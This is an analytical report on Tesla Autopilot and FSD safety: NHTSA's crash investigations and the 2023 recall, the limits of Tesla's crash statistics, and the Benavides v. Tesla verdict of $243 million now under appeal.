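Some exclusions are straightforward, such as crashes in which another driver hit the Tesla, because they reveal little about how well Autopilot keeps the Tesla's driver attentive. But the 131 unclear cases include four fatal crashes, and better data might have moved some of them into the main groups. NHTSA also left out 75 crashes involving FSD Beta, so its findings apply only to Autopilot. The count of 13 fatal crashes is therefore a minimum, and the often-quoted total of 956 greatly overstates the number of crashes in which NHTSA found a problem with Autopilot.

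Frontal impacts make up 57% of the relevant crashes in the in-depth review but 31% in the briefer one, where loss of traction is the largest group. NHTSA did not explain the difference, which may reflect changes in the cars or in which crashes came to the agency's attention. The totals therefore don't reliably show how common each type is on the road.

### What the drivers did before impact

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes that NHTSA could time, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In the 2017 report, most incidents left less than three seconds. Part of the difference is because the earlier sample included cases where another vehicle hit the Tesla.

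NHTSA could also determine how the driver had responded in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. One second of hard braking on a dry road slows a car by only about 16 mph, so most of these drivers did little to soften the impact.

One of the fatal crashes closely resembles those in Williston and Delray Beach. In July 2023, a 2023 Model Y travelling at highway speed near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. The road was a rural highway with cross traffic. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

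Four months earlier, a 2022 Model Y in North Carolina had hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA thought an attentive driver could have avoided that crash or made it less severe.

NHTSA found late or missing reactions across all versions of Tesla's hardware. Newer cameras and computers had evidently not solved the problem.

In the loss-of-traction crashes, drivers over-relied on Autopilot in a different way, by using it on slippery roads. Tesla advised against this, but the car allowed it. The cars generally left their lane almost as soon as they lost traction, and watching the road closely might not have helped much by then.

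### What a collection of crashes cannot show

NHTSA's 82% figure describes drivers who crashed, not Autopilot drivers in general, because drivers who look up and brake in time do not crash and so are not in the sample. People also brake late when driving manually, and NHTSA gave no comparable figure for them.

The visibility estimates also involve some hindsight. A vehicle on the road ahead may be in view for several seconds before a driver can tell that it has stopped. That could explain a late reaction in some of the faster crashes, but it is unlikely to explain one in the 19 crashes where the hazard was visible for at least ten seconds.

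NHTSA also did not determine whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents. It had no reliable crash rate, partly because of gaps in Tesla's data, and instead based its finding on a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers would have avoided, including some in which the driver had satisfied Tesla's attention checks.

That is a reasonable basis for a recall, because a product can be beneficial overall and still have a defect worth fixing. An airbag design, for example, can save many lives but occasionally injure someone because of a faulty part. But EA22002's findings do not prove that Teslas crash more often with Autopilot on.

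### How Tesla compared with other makers

NHTSA asked other manufacturers for information about their Level 2 systems and tested some of their cars. It compared how strongly each system controlled the car, where it worked, what it could detect, how it kept the driver engaged, how easy it was to switch on, and what it was called.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, reported that Autopilot was easier to engage than rival systems and took more control of the car, which made drivers more confident in it. Yet its checks on the driver were weak. NHTSA concluded that this mismatch had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and that the gap had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

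NHTSA did not name the rivals or publish scores for them, so outsiders cannot check the comparison in detail. The IIHS ratings from the previous month only partly support it. Several rivals also scored poorly on driver monitoring, so Tesla stood out for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere.

Copying a more cautious rival would not have closed the gap entirely, as the two fatal BlueCruise crashes show.

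NHTSA thought that differences in how companies learn of crashes did not fully explain Tesla's larger number of crash reports. Teslas can send crash data to the company automatically, while most of the rivals NHTSA questioned learned of crashes mainly from customers' claims.

### What the recall changed

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023. Eight weeks later, Tesla filed recall 23V838, stating that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

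In this wording, Tesla concedes a defect but treats misuse as something drivers do and the controls fail to stop. NHTSA went further and described the misuse as a result of the design, but it considered its analysis consistent with Tesla's filing. Outside the filing, Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene, Newsday reported. Both positions can be true, because a company can warn drivers clearly and still do too little to make sure they follow the warnings.

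The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting that starts Autosteer and cruise control with a single pull of the stalk, and switches both off if the driver overrides the steering |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks on the approach to traffic lights and stop signs |
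| Drivers may stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after the driver switches it on |
| Drivers may stop supervising later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are too small and too low on the screen | Larger text in a higher position, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

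The extra monitoring after activation addresses the lapse that MIT researchers filmed just after drivers turned on Autopilot, and it might have made a difference in the Delray Beach crash.

Tesla still did not restrict Autopilot to highways, although the NTSB had asked for such a limit in 2017. None of the five parts dealt directly with slippery roads, which accounted for 145 of the 467 crashes.

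Tesla delivered the remedy quickly because owners could download it. About 90% of the recalled cars had it by the end of March 2024, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). By the end of 2025, 98.8% had it, and fewer than 24,000 cars still needed the update. These figures show how many cars have the new software, but not whether it has made their drivers more attentive.

### Doubts about the remedy

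NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 on 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22002, to examine whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software, none with reported injuries. Nine were frontal impacts, six were losses of traction and five were steering overrides, so each type of crash from the original investigation had happened again.

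The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but they cannot show how much it helped. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA's briefer review found 216 crashes of these three types, or about 18 a month. At that rate, about 80 would have occurred between the recall filing and the opening of the query. The two figures are not fairly comparable, because many cars did not have the update for the whole period, crash reports can arrive late, and NHTSA called its count preliminary. Without those problems, a fall from 80 to 20 would be a large improvement.

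To measure the effect of the recall remedy, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven on Autopilot each week, with and without the remedy, and how often the cars had issued hands-on-wheel warnings. A comparison of crashes per mile would still be imperfect, because drivers who update their cars promptly may differ from those who don't. NHTSA does not appear to have published one.

NHTSA's own tests gave a more direct reason to doubt the remedy. Its engineers obscured the cabin camera and could not identify any difference in when warnings began between cars with and without the remedy. A driver who covered the camera might therefore get no earlier warning from a repaired car than from an unrepaired one. The result does not show how repaired cars behave when the camera has a clear view.

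The remedy for mode confusion also depends on the driver choosing it. In cars that received the update after sale, single-pull activation is off until the owner turns it on in a menu. Owners can switch it off again, and NHTSA's testers did so while driving. Drivers who don't understand how Autosteer cancels need this setting most, but they have little reason to look for it.

A manufacturer can also change a software remedy after installing it. Tesla had already changed the sensitivity and timing of the extra monitoring that follows activation, and NHTSA wanted to know why and what effect the changes had. An inspector can examine a replacement part years later, but with software the agency has to track which version each car is running.

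Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes and crashes caused by aquaplaning. NHTSA asked why Tesla had left them out of the recall. The updates may well have made the cars safer, but a formal recall would have obliged Tesla to acknowledge a defect and report how many cars it had fixed.

As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query, upgraded it or asked for a further recall. The query has been open for more than 31 months, although the target was eight. Tesla has since stopped putting Autosteer in new cars in the US, but the outcome still matters to the owners of about two million older cars.

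### When FSD breaks the traffic rules

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot was mainly about drivers who had stopped paying attention. On 7 October 2025 the agency opened PE25012, a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million cars with FSD, in which it is also examining whether paying attention is enough for a driver to supervise the software. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency wants to know whether some of FSD's unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision".

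The case began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD drove into an intersection on a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars in the red-light incidents appeared to have stopped completely before driving on. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has dealt with the problem at that intersection.

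In other reports, FSD crossed double yellow lines, turned into lanes of oncoming traffic, tried to enter a road the wrong way or drove straight on from turn-only lanes. Some drivers complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

These reports are biased toward incidents without a crash, which a collection of crashes would leave out. Of the 58 incidents, 44 came from complaints to NHTSA, and only three of those involved a crash. In the other 41, the driver may have intervened or there may have been nothing to hit. Drivers who never noticed that their car had run a red light would not have complained. The complaints are also allegations, and some drivers may have blamed the software for their own mistakes.

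By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 80 reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025): 62 complaints, 14 reports under the Standing General Order and four from the media. Publicity about the investigation may have prompted some of the new complaints. In September 2026, Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) still put the total at about 80 and reported that the case remained a preliminary evaluation with no recall. No later change in status appears to be public. By contrast, NHTSA has upgraded its separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility to an engineering analysis.

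Tesla's own records may contain many more incidents. In January 2026 it told NHTSA that a keyword search had left 8,313 records for staff to review by hand, though many would be unrelated to traffic violations. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) shows that Tesla expected to review about 300 records a day and then analyse ten relevant incidents a week. At ten a week, analysing 80 incidents would take eight weeks, and if 5% of the records proved relevant, analysing them would take about 42 weeks. NHTSA gave Tesla more time for some answers on 20 February and was still granting extensions on 20 March.

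The time a driver has to correct one of these errors depends on what the car does. The table gives rough times based on assumed figures, including hard braking at 7 m/s² where the driver has to stop.

| What the car does | Assumptions | Time the driver has |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls away from a red light | Accelerates at 2 m/s²; crossing traffic is 8 metres ahead | 2.5 seconds from when the car moves until the driver must be braking |
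| Approaches a red light without slowing | Travelling at 45 mph; would normally brake at 3 m/s² | 1.9 seconds from when the car should have started braking until the driver must be braking |
| Drifts or steers into an oncoming lane | Moves sideways at 1 metre per second from the middle of its lane | 0.9 seconds before the car crosses the line |

If the car pulls away from a red light, a driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds will stop it about three metres past the line. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds, the average in the pooled takeover studies, will stop too late. The car moves off just as it would on green, so the driver also has to notice that the light is still red.

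The car's approach to a red light is harder to supervise. The driver expects the car to brake, and for a moment cannot tell whether it is about to. If reacting takes 1.5 seconds, the driver has only 0.4 seconds to decide that the car has missed the light. A cautious driver could brake earlier every time, but would keep interrupting software that was about to stop the car anyway.

When the car steers into an oncoming lane, a driver with the same reaction time cannot keep it from crossing the line and can only steer back before meeting another vehicle. A driver already holding the wheel may react faster.

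Drivers would have longer to react if they knew the car's next manoeuvre in advance. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the violation, that includes the manoeuvre FSD planned and how it showed that plan to the driver. Tesla must also assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

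## What the crash statistics can and cannot show

NHTSA could find a defect in Autopilot without knowing whether the system prevents more crashes than it causes. Finding that out requires comparing crashes per mile on similar journeys with and without the automation. Tesla publishes figures that resemble this comparison and favour FSD. They are better evidence than some critics acknowledge, but they do not support Tesla's largest claims.

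### Tesla's figures

Teslas in the United States had one major collision for every 5.5 million miles driven with FSD, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had one every 2.2 million miles. Minor collisions occurred every 1.6 million miles with FSD and every 717,000 miles with manual driving and active safety features.

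Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies the company compiled to win approval for FSD in Europe, defines major and minor collisions. In a major collision, an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. In a minor one, none deploys, but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, regardless of who was at fault.

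There is a good case for taking this comparison seriously. Both groups consist of Teslas that record crashes in the same way. The numbers are also large enough to rule out luck, with 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles of FSD driving in North America between January and October 2025. FSD had the lower rate on every type of road:

| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual with active safety | Difference |
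|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

In its best-known and much bolder claim, Tesla promotes FSD as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of the company. The comparison is with the average American vehicle. The next table breaks it into steps, using the July figures above and older ones from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

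| Driving | Miles per major collision | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All US vehicles | 660,000 | |
| Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | 855,000 | 1.3 times |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 2.2 million | 2.6 times |
| Teslas with FSD on | 5.5 million | 2.5 times |

The three steps multiply to a little over eight, but only the last involves FSD. Most of the remaining difference comes from comparing modern cars with older ones that lack automatic braking. The average American car is more than 12 years old.

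Even Teslas without active safety features have a lower reported crash rate than the national average. The difference cannot be due to FSD, so it must reflect who drives these cars, where they drive them, or how Tesla counts crashes.

Tesla counts crashes differently for the national average than for its own fleet. To get the national average, it divides total US vehicle miles by a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one was towed away. Many towed cars have airbags that did not deploy, so the national figure includes crashes that Tesla would not count as major in its own fleet. In a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that Tesla could have used federal data on airbag deployments instead.

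Tesla acknowledges that the national estimate has limitations and correctly calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct one. The claim to test is therefore the roughly 2.5-fold difference in that comparison.

### How the mix of roads can mislead

Suppose driver assistance makes no difference to safety, and every car has 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 in towns, whether or not the system is on. But drivers mostly use the system on motorways.

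| Driving | Share on motorways | Share in towns | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 |
| Manual | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4 |

Assisted driving looks more than twice as safe, although the system has not prevented a single crash.

The real difference in road mix is smaller. In 2025, highways accounted for 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features. Tesla's published counts allow a correction for this difference. If FSD had crashed at the manual rate on each type of road, it would have had about 753 major collisions, but it had 382. The correction reduces FSD's advantage in the same data from a factor of 2.5 to about 2.0, so road mix explains less than half of the gap.

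The same effect can also make FSD look worse. Motorhead reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 safety report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall rate of major collisions by about 7%.

### Differences that road type does not remove

Tesla says it cannot adjust its fleet figures for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of manoeuvres, and describes the results as "observational associations", not proof of cause. If drivers turn FSD off in heavy rain, the most dangerous miles on a highway count as manual driving. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, calls this the problem of "easy miles". In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he adds that people who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers or live in places with better roads.

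The cars may differ too. The FSD figures come only from Teslas with the company's fourth-generation computer, but Tesla describes the manual group only as cars with active safety features, so some of those cars are probably older.

In a study of lane changes, Tesla compared FSD with manual driving only in cars with the newer computer. On highways, FSD had eight minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, while manual drivers had 528 in 106 million. This result is hard to believe as a measure of driving skill, because the rates differ a hundredfold, while the overall rates of minor collisions on highways differ only about twofold. Drivers may be taking over for the hardest merges, which would leave FSD with the easy ones.

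Tesla's older Autopilot figures also suggest that drivers' choices about where to use the system affect the statistics. InsideEVs reports that in the third quarter of 2018, Teslas went 3.35 million miles between crashes with Autopilot and 1.92 million without it. In the first quarter of 2025, the distances were 7.44 million and 1.51 million. Autopilot's apparent advantage grew from 1.7 times to 4.9 times, partly because the distance between crashes without it fell. Drivers may have used Autopilot for more of their motorway miles, so that town driving made up more of the miles without it. This is a simpler explanation than Tesla drivers becoming more reckless, though that is also possible.

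### Crashes in the wrong column, or in none

A driver who sees a hazard may switch FSD off and crash anyway. If the crash happens six seconds after the switch-off, Tesla counts it as manual driving. NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

NHTSA's Autopilot investigation gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. It found 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have overridden Autosteer by accident, and a five-second rule could miss up to 12 of them.

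The rule can also count crashes against FSD unfairly. The NTSB found that the driver in the Katy, Texas, crash had overridden FSD, so counting it as an FSD crash would be of little help in judging how well the software drives.

Tesla's count misses other crashes because the car has to send its data over a mobile network, and a severe impact can destroy the antenna. NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla had not learned about from its cars' data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. The count can miss crashes during manual driving for the same reason, so the missing data distorts the comparison with other cars more than the comparison between FSD and manual driving in Teslas.

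Airbags fired in only 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021, according to NHTSA, so counting only those crashes also leaves out most of the total. Tesla's category of minor collisions includes some of the rest, but it can miss a crash that kills someone outside the car. If a two-tonne car travelling at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg person, the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h. That is far below the 8 km/h threshold, so the collision may count as neither major nor minor unless a protective device fires.

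None of these errors is likely to erase FSD's advantage by itself. Eliminating the adjusted factor of 2.0 would take about 371 more major FSD collisions, which would nearly double the number Tesla counted. But the errors' effects multiply, so if easier conditions, newer cars and missing crashes each inflated FSD's advantage by 25%, together they would account for a factor of 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, or 1.95. Those percentages are hypothetical, and nobody outside Tesla has the data to calculate the real ones.

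### Whether drivers' attention cancels the gains

Tesla's figures for 2024 and 2025 offer a weak test of whether drivers' attention declines as fast as the software improves. On urban collector roads, the rate of major collisions with FSD fell by a statistically significant 43%. If drivers on those roads became less attentive, the effect was too small to cancel the improvement in the software.

On highways, the rate of major collisions rose by 17% and the rate of minor ones fell by 6%, but neither change was statistically significant. The software may have improved less on highways, where it was already good, or drivers may have relaxed as it improved. The crash counts cannot show which explanation is right. The mix of drivers using FSD also changed as its mileage grew more than fourfold.

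Tesla offers more direct evidence about attention. It tracked where drivers looked in the five seconds before 28,307 lane changes in Europe. Before moving right, 91.8% of drivers using FSD made at least one relevant check, compared with 81.4% of those driving manually. Before moving left, the shares were 92.4% and 90.7%. Tesla calls this "strong evidence against overreliance or complacency".

But the cars belonged to Tesla's engineering fleet, so the drivers were not ordinary owners who had got used to the software over several months. Tesla says the results were consistent with drives by untrained people, but those were demonstration drives. Tesla also counted a look at the car's screen as a relevant check. In a left-hand-drive Tesla the screen is to the driver's right, which might explain some of the larger difference before moves to the right.

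Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would measure the software and its supervising driver together. If FSD with a supervisor crashes half as often as a person driving alone, that does not show how often FSD would crash without the supervisor. A driver who takes "nine times fewer collisions" as a reason to stop watching removes the supervision that helped produce that figure. Markey and Blumenthal warned NHTSA that misleading statistics can encourage this kind of over-reliance.

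### European results

Tesla has also published crash figures for European customers, who began using FSD in April 2026. According to EVwire (2026), they had no collisions in 41.9 million kilometres of highway driving using FSD by 26 July. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 collisions in 429.3 million kilometres. At that rate, there would have been between eight and nine collisions over FSD's highway mileage.

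A count of zero collisions is unlikely to be luck, but it can't give a precise ratio of crash rates. Tesla's claim that FSD was 8.5 times safer on these highways is close to the ratio that results from counting one collision instead of zero.

Off the highway, IT之家 reports six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres and a claimed advantage of 2.8 times. With so few collisions, chance alone gives that advantage a 95% range of about 1.3 to 7.6 times. The European figures are subject to the same uncertainty about when and where drivers choose to switch FSD on.

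### What insurers and outside researchers can add

Insurance records avoid some of the problems with Tesla's data, because an owner can claim for a damaged car whether or not an airbag deployed or the antenna survived. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, compiles these claims. Koopman describes Tesla's record for injury and medical claims as "lackluster", and reports that IIHS regards features like FSD as conveniences, not safety features.

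This gives some reason to doubt that FSD greatly reduces injuries, but it does not contradict Tesla's figures outright. Insurers' averages for a model cover all its driving, including cars without FSD and miles driven with it switched off, and they depend on who buys the car. If owners use FSD for a small share of their miles, even a large benefit could be hard to see in these averages.

A fairer test of partial automation would compare two versions of the same car, both with automatic emergency braking but only one with automated steering. Otherwise, the comparison counts the benefit of emergency braking as a benefit of automated steering. Koopman makes a similar adjustment to Tesla's November 2025 figures. On highways, FSD's advantage was 5.9 times over the average US vehicle but only 1.8 times over Teslas with active safety features.

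Koopman does not accept 1.8 as the true benefit either. He thinks a comparison in matched conditions could show that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving, or that it is not. He points to a method published in January 2025 for building better human benchmarks, and notes that Waymo compares its driverless taxis with a more carefully constructed benchmark. Outsiders cannot do the same for FSD without knowing when and where people used it.

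His conclusion that Tesla's report shows nothing useful is too strong for the data Tesla has released since. The counts by road type show that Teslas had fewer recorded collisions per mile with FSD on than in manual driving, and that the mix of roads does not explain all of the difference. They do not show how much of the rest FSD caused.

### What the federal crash reports leave out

Crash reports filed under the Standing General Order give the public a source other than Tesla's own safety reports. The number of reports is rising quickly. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported that July 2026 was a record month, with 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, four of them fatal.

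Motorhead counted 950 reported crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026. Of these, 536 were on highways, up 160% from a year earlier, and 414 were elsewhere, up 186%. The post concludes that crashes grew faster than mileage and that FSD has become less safe than human drivers. But NHTSA does not collect the mileage needed to turn its reports into a crash rate, so the rise shows that more people are being hurt or put at risk, but not whether each mile has become more dangerous. The reports also cover Autopilot, so the counts don't measure FSD alone.

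Late reports make trends harder to read. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ25002, into whether Tesla was complying with the order. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) cites more than 120 reports, many of which Tesla filed several months or more after the crash. In most cases, the deadline had been one or five days after Tesla learned of the crash. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to check the cause of the delays and whether any reports were still missing or incomplete.

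Tesla also asks NHTSA to treat details of its crashes as confidential business information. Markey and Blumenthal say Tesla is the only company that does so routinely, and they asked NHTSA why it allows this.

In September 2026, the news site Electrek began matching news reports of fatal crashes to Tesla's redacted filings (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). In one match, a 2021 Model Y left a highway in Alabama and killed a 29-year-old woman (Lambert, 2026, *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother*). In another, a 2024 Model Y ran off Interstate 35 in Missouri and killed its driver (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*).

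Police may tell the public little about whether automation was in use, as a third crash shows. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed the grass median of Route 55, hit a tree and struck an oncoming SUV, killing its 68-year-old driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, but they did not mention automation. Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). In November, Hill and Parkinson used the same kind of records to report three more fatal crashes (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

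The public versions of these records do not show whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD. A report that the system was "engaged" is also weak evidence of the cause, since the order covers any use in the 30 seconds before the crash. A car that leaves the road may have steered itself off, or its driver may have fallen asleep, overridden the steering by accident or swerved on purpose. The redacted reports do not distinguish between these possibilities, though the car's logs could help investigators do so.

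### What would settle the question

Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to collect miles travelled, the number of cars in use, road types, operating conditions and the method behind any safety claim a company makes in public. With this data, researchers could compare FSD and manual driving on the same kind of road in the same weather and light. They would also need the car's age, the software version and the system's state for at least 30 seconds before each crash. Matching Tesla's records to police reports and insurance claims would reveal crashes that the cars failed to transmit.

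Even then, researchers could not fully correct for drivers' choices about when to use FSD, but a randomised trial could. Tesla could take a large group of owners without FSD, give it to a random half for a year, and count every crash in both halves, whether or not the software was on. Researchers would not have to decide whether to attribute a crash six seconds after a takeover to FSD. The count would also include any crashes that FSD indirectly caused during manual driving, for example because drivers had got out of practice.

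Such a trial would have to be large. At Tesla's 2025 rates, a car driven manually for 12,000 miles a year has about a 0.6% annual chance of a major collision. If the owners who receive FSD used it for 30% of their miles, and it halved the risk on those miles, their overall collision rate would fall by 15%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 106,000 cars in each group. Tesla had more than 1.48 million FSD subscribers worldwide by the summer of 2026, according to IT之家, so it could run a trial this large.

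## How courts have divided responsibility

A court hearing a crash lawsuit has to decide whether a defect in the car's design, or in what the maker told the driver, helped cause a person's injuries. It does not have to decide whether Autopilot makes driving safer overall. In most Autopilot cases, the driver had also done something that Tesla warned against. The difficult question is how much of the blame belongs to Tesla if the company could foresee that drivers would do it.

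Under US product-liability law, misuse by the customer does not automatically excuse the manufacturer. Florida courts, for example, use two tests for a defective design, described in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under both tests, the court judges a car by the technology that existed when the maker built it, and the injured person must also prove that the defect helped cause the injury.

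### The Key Largo crash

The leading case is Benavides v. Tesla. After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

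The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida lists the facts both sides accepted before trial. On this kind of road, Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which raised the speed to 62 mph but left the automated steering on. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. It later detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no warning and did not brake.

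McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away if he had been looking. At 62 mph, the car covers that distance in 11 seconds. A driver who braked hard after 1.5 seconds would have stopped in about 97 metres.

McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and that stopping at stop signs was his job. But he also thought the car would stop for a parked car, and he counted on it to make up for a lapse. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Judge Beth Bloom cited this expectation when she ruled that McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible.

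### Three missing features and a warning

The plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon, argued that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers better, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane.

Tesla's manual reserved Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could still use it on a two-lane rural road. If Autosteer had been unavailable there, he would have had to steer for himself. But the plaintiffs' experts accepted that this would not have stopped him from accelerating, and one conceded that he could have been distracted by his phone anyway. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

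The argument about monitoring seems more persuasive. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for ignoring warnings in the three months he had owned the car, including one on the trip that ended in the crash. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot. The car already counted strikeouts and locked him out briefly, so a longer lockout would apparently have needed no new hardware, and attentive drivers would have kept the feature. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought the suspensions Tesla introduced in its 2023 recall would "probably" have kept McGee off Autopilot that day, though nobody can know whether he would still have reached for the phone on the floor.

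The plaintiffs' case on automatic braking was weaker. Tesla said no car in 2019 could brake automatically for an object off the road and outside its lane, and the plaintiffs' other expert, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have worked. The Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, argues that more sensitive braking would make cars stop for hazards that aren't there.

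The plaintiffs also claimed Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Judge Bloom let the jury consider this claim, partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen. Tesla argued that McGee had neither read nor followed its warnings, so better ones would have made no difference.

Judge Bloom dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation because, as the law firm WSHB explains, Tesla owed the plaintiffs no direct duty that could support it. The plaintiffs were bystanders who had not bought the car based on Tesla's claims. Tesla's marketing still came up at the trial, but it was only loosely connected to the crash. McGee had probably watched online videos about the car, including one of people driving without their hands, but he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy it.

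### Tesla's defence

Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the crash was "entirely the doing of a driver who was reckless in the extreme". It said McGee was speeding and looking away, and that no car on sale would have stopped while he was pressing the accelerator. Tesla added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless people while protecting many others, and that holding manufacturers liable for the reckless few would discourage them from offering such features.

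That is a reasonable worry, but the risk-utility test is about whether Tesla should have built a safer version of Autopilot, not whether drivers would be better off without it. Tesla also said that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified any comparable car in 2019 with all three of the features they wanted. Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, had two of them, a limit to mapped highways and a camera facing the driver.

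### How the jury reached $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found that Tesla had sold a defective product and that the defect was a legal cause of the crash. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The table applies that split to the awards reported by Exlitem, a legal information site.

| Award | Jury's figure | What Tesla must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's mother | $35 million | $11.55 million |
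| Benavides Leon's father | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Compensatory damages make up for a loss, so Tesla pays only its 33% share of them. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. Punitive damages, which make up 82% of what Tesla owes, punish the company for its own conduct and do not depend directly on how the jury divided responsibility.

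Jurors have no formula for dividing fault, and another jury might have chosen a different split. The percentages also don't show which of the alleged defects persuaded the jury.

### The appeal

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

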